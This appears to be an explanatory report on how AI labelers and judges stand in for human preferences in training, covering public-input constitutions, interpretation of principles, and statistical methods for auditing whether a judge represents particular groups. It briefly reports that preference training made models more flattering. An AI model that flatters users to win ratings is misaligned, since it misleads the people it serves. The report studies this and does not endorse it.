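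The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, to propose rules for an AI chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything that this kind of training couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

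To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and multiplied the groups' levels of support:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

The cutoff was about 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in group A and 60% of group B would score 0.60 and fail, even if group A were twice as large as group B and so 87% of all participants supported it. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

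*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The cutoff requires more than a majority, but it protects only people who dominate one of the two voting groups. If 5% of each group had a disability and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily. The cutoff also removes most contested statements, which are where the choice of population matters most.

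The researchers took the statements that passed, merged similar ones, and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". As in the original Constitutional AI, an AI labeler then applied these instructions to pairs of responses, and its choices became the harmlessness labels for a new model.

The researchers trained a second model the same way, but with Anthropic's own constitution. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human labels, so using the public's principles changed only part of the training.

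About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on bad behavior to avoid. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful, but judged the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which corresponds to Anthropic's version winning about 53% of comparisons.

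On OpinionQA, the model with the public's principles matched every political group's opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. So principles from a representative sample of Americans made the model's stated opinions less like Americans' own. This may not be a failure, because people may want a chatbot to be impartial on questions where they themselves take sides. A similarity score therefore can't show whether a model follows the principles people gave it.

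### Public input on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask them to write principles or read the Spec. The rankings are true preference labels, unlike the votes that Huang and colleagues collected.

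OpenAI then had an AI labeler rank the same responses according to the Spec. When the labeler was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an average over all participants, so a particular country or religious group could have agreed much less often.

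Researchers and a reasoning model looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some and rejected the rest. Some of the adopted changes only clarified wording that people had found ambiguous. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec, and it weighed people's preferences against its safety policy and product plans. It didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so it can't be sure that the changes match what they wanted.

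### One principle, several interpretations

Even if older tenants write the principle, the labeler has to interpret it. Suppose they ask for the response that is "most respectful". One model might choose the apologetic note because it is polite to the landlord. Another might choose the letter about tenants' rights because it treats the tenant as able to stand up for themselves. Both would be following the instruction, but their labels would train chatbots to behave differently.

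OpenAI acknowledges that its labeler's rankings depend on which model applies the Spec, and that earlier training on human preferences probably affects how that model interprets it. Its example is a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to quite different rankings depending on how a model interprets it. The same problem affects the proposed changes to the Spec. A disagreement with the public may come from a model misreading a rule, and rewording the rule for that model could make it worse for another.

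In Anthropic's test of political neutrality, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs. If two labelers agreed that often on 100,000 preference labels, 8,000 labels would depend on which one the developer used. Those disagreements wouldn't be random, since Claude and GPT-5 differed consistently on certain kinds of answers. People also interpret instructions differently, as the DICES safety raters did when a chatbot changed the subject, but one AI labeler can apply a single interpretation to every label.

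The chatbot that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles shows how a model can fill in a principle's meaning. The public had asked for objectivity. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the chatbot explained why scientists know it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model declined more often than Anthropic's. Both behaviors could count as objectivity, but the public never voted on which questions have an objective answer. It also didn't decide what should happen when two principles conflict, so the researchers left those trade-offs to the model.

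Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. It also describes earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. A developer who wants to represent a particular group probably needs that finer control, because most groups would accept "be respectful" but disagree about what it requires.

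### Whose values current constitutions express

Neither company's main document claims to express the values of a particular public. Askell and colleagues call Claude's constitution the final authority on Anthropic's own vision for Claude. However, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks might inform the constitution, but says it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That is far more people than took part in *Collective Constitutional AI*, but they weren't a representative sample, and their hopes for AI aren't principles that a labeler can apply.

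OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the guidance around five values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

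Relying more on broad values and judgment may help in unfamiliar situations, but it probably gives the model more room for interpretation. For example, almost any group would endorse "care", but if a tenant is too anxious to face the landlord, a model could show care by writing a note to the landlord or by encouraging the tenant to call.

### Users, citizens, experts or the people affected

The case for using users' preferences is that users have to live with the responses and are easy to ask. But they can give high ratings to responses that aren't good for them. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's preferences made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with those traits. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Users may also overlook harm to others. OpenAI noted that its participants judged individual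 responses without necessarily considering wider risks, such as large-scale, targeted political persuasion.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues for legitimate input from everyone an AI system affects, not only its users. A landlord who receives the letter about tenants' rights is affected by the chatbot without using it. Huang and colleagues add that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognize the harm. But the people affected change from prompt to prompt, so a developer can't recruit one panel to represent them all.

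A representative sample of citizens is easier to define. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. People who lose a vote may still accept the result if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. But someone has to choose which country's citizens to ask, and small decisions can exclude people. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without the screen had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have removed many people whom AI would later affect.

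The case for using experts' labels is strongest where a response can be factually wrong or dangerous in ways most people wouldn't notice. Few tenants would want a popular vote on whether a landlord can legally change the locks. But what counts as safe depends partly on values, and Google's experts often disagreed with the DICES raters about it. Ali and colleagues argue that expert knowledge should support democratic participation instead of replacing it. A developer could use lawyers' labels for legal accuracy and tenants' labels for tone. This seems more sensible than choosing one population for everything, though someone would still have to decide which questions are legal and which are matters of taste.

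At present, AI companies choose whose preferences the labeler stands in for. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, objects that under Claude's constitution, Anthropic decides. It argues that a very thorough document makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them, and that some of these questions, such as whether militaries should use AI to choose bombing targets, belong to legislatures and treaties. The argument is strong for military targeting but weaker for everyday responses, because no legislature will decide how a chatbot should word a note about late rent, and a developer still has to train the model on somebody's preferences.

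OpenAI suggests it could eventually offer several sets of default behavior, each reflecting a different perspective. That would reduce the need to pick one population, though the company would still choose which perspectives to offer and what limits apply to all of them. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them, but Lawfare points out that it isn't yet clear whether outside examiners will have any real authority to change Claude's constitution.

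## How to audit whom an AI labeler represents

An AI labeler may not represent the population it was meant to, so someone has to check. Suppose a company that makes a chatbot for tenants says its AI judge represents its users. An outsider can't test this until the company specifies which users it means, what the AI judges for them and how large a mismatch it would accept. "Our users" could mean everyone with an account, or the small group who send most of the messages. The judge's ratings could also match users' ratings on tone but differ on what counts as harmful.

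An auditor can then collect labels from users and compare them with the judge's. But users disagree with each other, so no judge could match all of them. If the judge picks the same response as a user 65% of the time, that may be a poor result, or it may be as good as any other user would get. The auditor therefore also needs to know how often users agree with each other.

### Comparing the judge with one more person

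Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. When the labels are categories, such as which of two responses is better, it works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The auditor sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining people.
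3. The auditor computes the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. A t-test shows whether the judge's share falls short of the person's by less than a set margin. If so, the judge wins against that person.
5. The auditor repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

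The margin reflects how much accuracy the auditor would give up for cheaper labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the judge would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

Suppose the auditor sets aside a tenant named Maria. Out of 100 pairs of responses, the judge matches the other tenants better on 15, Maria matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge's share is 80% and Maria's is 85%, a shortfall of 0.05. With these numbers the standard error is 0.059, so for a margin of 0.1:

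$$t = \frac{0.05 - 0.1}{0.059} = -0.8$$

Even before correcting for multiple tests, the judge needs a value below about −1.7 to win, so it doesn't beat Maria. With a margin of 0.2, the result is −2.5 and the judge wins. The labels are the same in both cases, so a company that chose its margin after seeing the results could often choose whether the judge wins.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Most of the datasets contain labels for single items, but in one, MT-Bench, experts compare two chatbot conversations. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, and no model passed, even with the generous margin for experts.

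Passing this test would not have shown that a model represented everyone, because Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge always gives the majority's label. If 60% of tenants prefer the apologetic note to the letter about tenants' rights, the ideal judge picks the note every time. The test can show that a judge is a good substitute for one more annotator, but a judge can get a perfect score without ever choosing the minority's label.

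### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random to form a panel.
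3. Compute inter-annotator agreement across all the panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
4. Replace one randomly chosen label in each panel with the judge's label, and compute agreement again.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. The judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree. If *R* is the agreement between people, then for panels of three:

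$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (1 - R)$$

If tenants' agreement is 0.40, for example, the margin is 0.06, so agreement could fall to about 0.34.

In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than people. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of them. It accepted fewer than 5% of less accurate judges. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompting method for each model, models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations.

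A judge that labels at random can stay within the sliding margin when people barely agree. A panel of three has three pairs of labels, and the judge's label is in two of them. Random labels would remove the agreement in those two pairs, leaving about a third of the original agreement. If people's agreement is 0.30, it would fall by 0.20, far more than the margin of 0.07. If their agreement is 0.10, it would fall by about 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09.

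In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed below that. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below this level, so a pass on them means little. MultiPref, a dataset of choices between written responses, was an exception, with annotator agreement of 0.28. Swapping in labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, so Gemini matched the annotators better than they matched each other.

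### One pool and thirteen groups

An auditor who knows each annotator's background can run the same test within a group by drawing every panel from that group's labels. Omar and colleagues did this with the DICES safety ratings, for which annotators rated single conversations rather than choosing between responses.

When the panels came from all 123 raters, four models passed: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The researchers then required a pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma, a small open-weight model, passed in all 13. The other three failed in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

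A pooled test can hide such a failure because small groups supply few of the labels. Latinx raters were 22 of the 123, or 18%. If a judge agreed with 80% of everyone else's labels but only 50% of Latinx raters' labels, its overall agreement would be about 75%, only five points below its agreement with everyone else. Omar and colleagues also simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group that hold different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than people did.

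The Latinx result is less clear than it first appears, because the test wasn't equally strict for every group:

| Raters | Number | Agreement within the group | Margin | Margin as a share of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 61% |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 49% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.082 | 46% |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 32% |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 30% |

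A judge could reduce agreement among white raters by more than half and still be within the margin, while random labels would reduce it by about two thirds. A pass for white raters is therefore weak evidence. Latinx raters agreed with each other most, which made their test the hardest to pass. This doesn't fully explain the failures, because Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra passed among Black raters, where the test was nearly as strict. But eight of the 13 groups had agreement below the researchers' recommended minimum of 0.2, and all the failures were narrow.

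With 13 tests, some narrow failures are bound to happen by chance. Suppose a judge is good enough for every group and passes each test 95% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass all 13 only 51% of the time. If it passed each test 88% of the time, the rate in the simulations with 100 items, it would pass all 13 only 19% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because each rater belongs to four of the DICES groups and the tests are therefore not independent.

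A judge that is unacceptable for every group can also pass by chance. It could have up to a 5% chance of passing each test, and so up to a 49% chance of passing at least one of 13 independent tests. A company could then advertise only the group whose test the judge passed. Trying several prompts and reporting the best one, as Omar and colleagues did, gives a judge more chances to pass. An auditor should fix the groups and the prompt in advance and repeat any narrow result with new labels.

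Omar and colleagues offer another version of the test for auditors who want a judge to preserve disagreement. A judge fails this version if it raises agreement by more than the margin, because its labels are then more uniform than people's. This version needs much more data. With 300 items, it passed judges exactly as noisy as the simulated people only 52% of the time. Both versions use one label per item from the judge, so neither shows whether the judge's probabilities match how a group splits. The similarity score from the opinion surveys is better suited to that.

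An auditor could use Meta's Community Alignment dataset to run a group-wise test on real preference labels. Each country could be tested separately, using the prompts for which at least three participants from that country chose among the same responses.

### How many labels an audit needs

About 100 items can be enough to decide whether a judge is an acceptable substitute for a person. It takes far more data to show that a judge matches one group better than another. Suppose a judge agrees with 65% of younger tenants' choices and 60% of older tenants' choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs this many labels from each group:

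$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula squares the gap, so detecting a ten-point gap (60% against 70%) takes about 350 labels per group. Correcting for 13 comparisons raises the number of labels per group for the five-point gap to about 2,600.

The formula assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one person labels many pairs, and someone with unusual taste will disagree with the judge again and again. The standard adjustment multiplies the number of labels by the design effect:

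$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of labels per person and *ρ* is the correlation between labels from the same person. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it means that people's individual rates of agreement with the judge have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For the five-point gap, it has this effect:

| Labels per person | Design effect | Labels per group | People per group |
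|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,070 | 101 |

An auditor needs at least about 74 people per group, no matter how many labels each person gives. Many of the datasets behind the findings on race have fewer. The auditor needs somewhat fewer labels if both groups judge the same pairs, because differences between the pairs then affect both groups alike.

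Shared working conditions can further reduce the amount of information that labels provide. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to annotators who work for the same vendor on the same kind of material. If labels within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so the result is an illustration.

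### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A company that can't afford thousands of labels from each group can still use a small human sample to correct a large set of AI labels. The method, prediction-powered inference (2023), measures the AI labeler's average error on items that people have also labeled and removes that error from its result on everything else.

Suppose the company wants to know how often older tenants prefer its new chatbot to the old one. The judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses and prefers the new chatbot in 70%. Older tenants label a separate random sample of 200 pairs and prefer the new chatbot in 60%, while the judge prefers it in 72% of the same 200. The estimate is:

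$$\text{estimate} = 0.60 + \lambda\,(0.70 - 0.72)$$

In the basic method, *λ* is 1 and the estimate is 58%. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose *λ* according to how well the judge predicts the human labels, because the basic method can do worse than human labels alone when the judge is poor. If the judge and the tenants disagree on 48 of the 200 pairs (24%), the best *λ* is about 0.53:

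| Method | Share preferring the new chatbot | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI labels alone | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Basic correction (*λ* = 1) | 58% | ±6.6 points |
| PPI++ (*λ* = 0.53) | 59% | ±5.9 points |

The AI labels alone give the most precise answer, but also the most misleading one. The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 AI labels then add only as much precision as about 60 extra human labels would. If the judge had disagreed with the tenants on 14% of the pairs instead of 24%, with the same average error, the AI labels would have added as much precision as about 200 human labels.

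*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. By this rule, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example it is 0.24, between the two thresholds. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to compute a correction.

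The correction is still needed when an AI judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations of numerical scores, tests on uncorrected AI scores were most likely to show a false difference when that agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error produces narrow margins of error, so even a small bias looks significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

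The human sample determines whom the corrected result represents. If younger tenants labeled the same 200 pairs and preferred the new chatbot in 50%, the basic method would give 48%. Using the same 10,000 AI labels, the company would then conclude that older tenants prefer the new chatbot and younger tenants slightly prefer the old one. A sample from all users would represent users in general and could hide this difference.

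The correction also requires the human-labeled pairs to be a random sample of the kind of pairs the judge labels. If the company sends tenants only the easy pairs, it will underestimate the judge's error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the method with an older correction from medical testing, which uses a test's rates of missed cases and false alarms. They proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates in large samples. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score describes a whole query.

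All of these methods correct an average and leave the individual labels unchanged. This is enough to compare two chatbots, but a reward model trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn the judge's errors. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the judge's individual predictions so that its confidence matches people's choices within many kinds of comparison at once. For example, it can reduce a judge's overconfidence in answers from its own model family. Because the paper groups answers rather than people, a developer who wanted to correct a judge toward older tenants in the same way would need older tenants' labels for the calibration.

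### What can undermine an audit

A model may have seen a public test set in training. DICES has been public since 2023, so some of the models that passed may have learned from its ratings. An auditor can avoid this by collecting labels on new conversations and keeping them private until the audit is over.

The auditor also has to include items on which the groups agree. In the *Voir Dire* picture test, Lee, Sharma and colleagues separated 360 disputed pictures from 227 that both the American and Chinese pools rated highly and 39 that both rated poorly. Lenient scoring can look like agreement with one group. The poorly rated pictures help the auditor recognize it, because a lenient judge will rate them higher than either group did.

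Annotators' working conditions, as well as their backgrounds, may affect the human labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of the labels come from people under this strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall share choosing it rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, and checking against other labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal it.

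This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders can run on a finished chatbot. It uses 200 prompts, a quarter neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or possible danger, and measures how quickly and strongly the chatbot offers validation. The audit could find the pattern but not its cause, since a company might also have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. Finding the cause would require records of what annotators had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks, which outsiders rarely get. But in their own audits, auditors can record session times, keep sessions short and check whether people's choices drift.

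An audit applies only to the version of the judge tested. An update can change a model's answers to the same prompt, as happened with ChatGPT's simulated survey answers, and changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the test by Omar and colleagues on five of 17 datasets when it reasoned step by step, and on nine when its answer was the majority vote across three kinds of prompt. A company that updates its judge or rewrites the instructions needs to run at least a smaller version of the audit again.

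Outsiders usually can't see the judge or its prompt. A company could keep both secret and still let an auditor submit pairs of responses and receive the judge's labels. The auditor would keep the human labels private, so the company couldn't tune the judge to match them. But the company could send the auditor's pairs to a better judge than the one it normally uses. To guard against this, the auditor could also draw a random sample of labels from the company's training data and ask people from each group to label the same pairs.

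### What developers disclose

Published information about labelers varies widely. In 2022, OpenAI reported the nationality, age and education of some of InstructGPT's labelers, and Anthropic reported the race, age and education of many of its red-teaming workers. More recent documents often include less about people. For example, the two companies' 2025 reports on political neutrality don't include any human grader's politics.

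According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would report confidence intervals and reduce the errors of AI judges. Both steps would make results more reliable, but a company could take them using labels from 40 contractors without disclosing who they were. Evaluators would also need to report the makeup of this reference pool, because correcting the judge's errors moves the result toward the pool's preferences.

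### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report exactly which claim the auditor tested and how easily the result could have gone the other way. It should state:

- the group that the judge is supposed to represent, how the auditor recruited its members, and who was left out
- the number of people in each group, the number of labels from each person, and a margin of error that accounts for repeated labels
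- whether people rated single responses or chose between them, and where the prompts and responses came from
- the model version, the full prompt, the settings and the date, or which of these the company withheld
- whether the items were public before the model's training ended
- how well the members of each group agree with each other, next to how well the judge agrees with them
- the margin for passing, the reason for it, and confirmation that the auditor set it before seeing the results
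- every group and prompt tested, including failures, and any correction for multiple tests
- how often the judge uses each rating, and how often its choice changes when the responses swap places
- how the judge's probabilities compare with each group's split on items that divide the group
- the annotators' pay, instructions and session lengths, and any distressing material they saw
- who paid for the audit, and whether the company could edit or block the report
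- which changes to the judge, its prompt or the user base would require a new audit.
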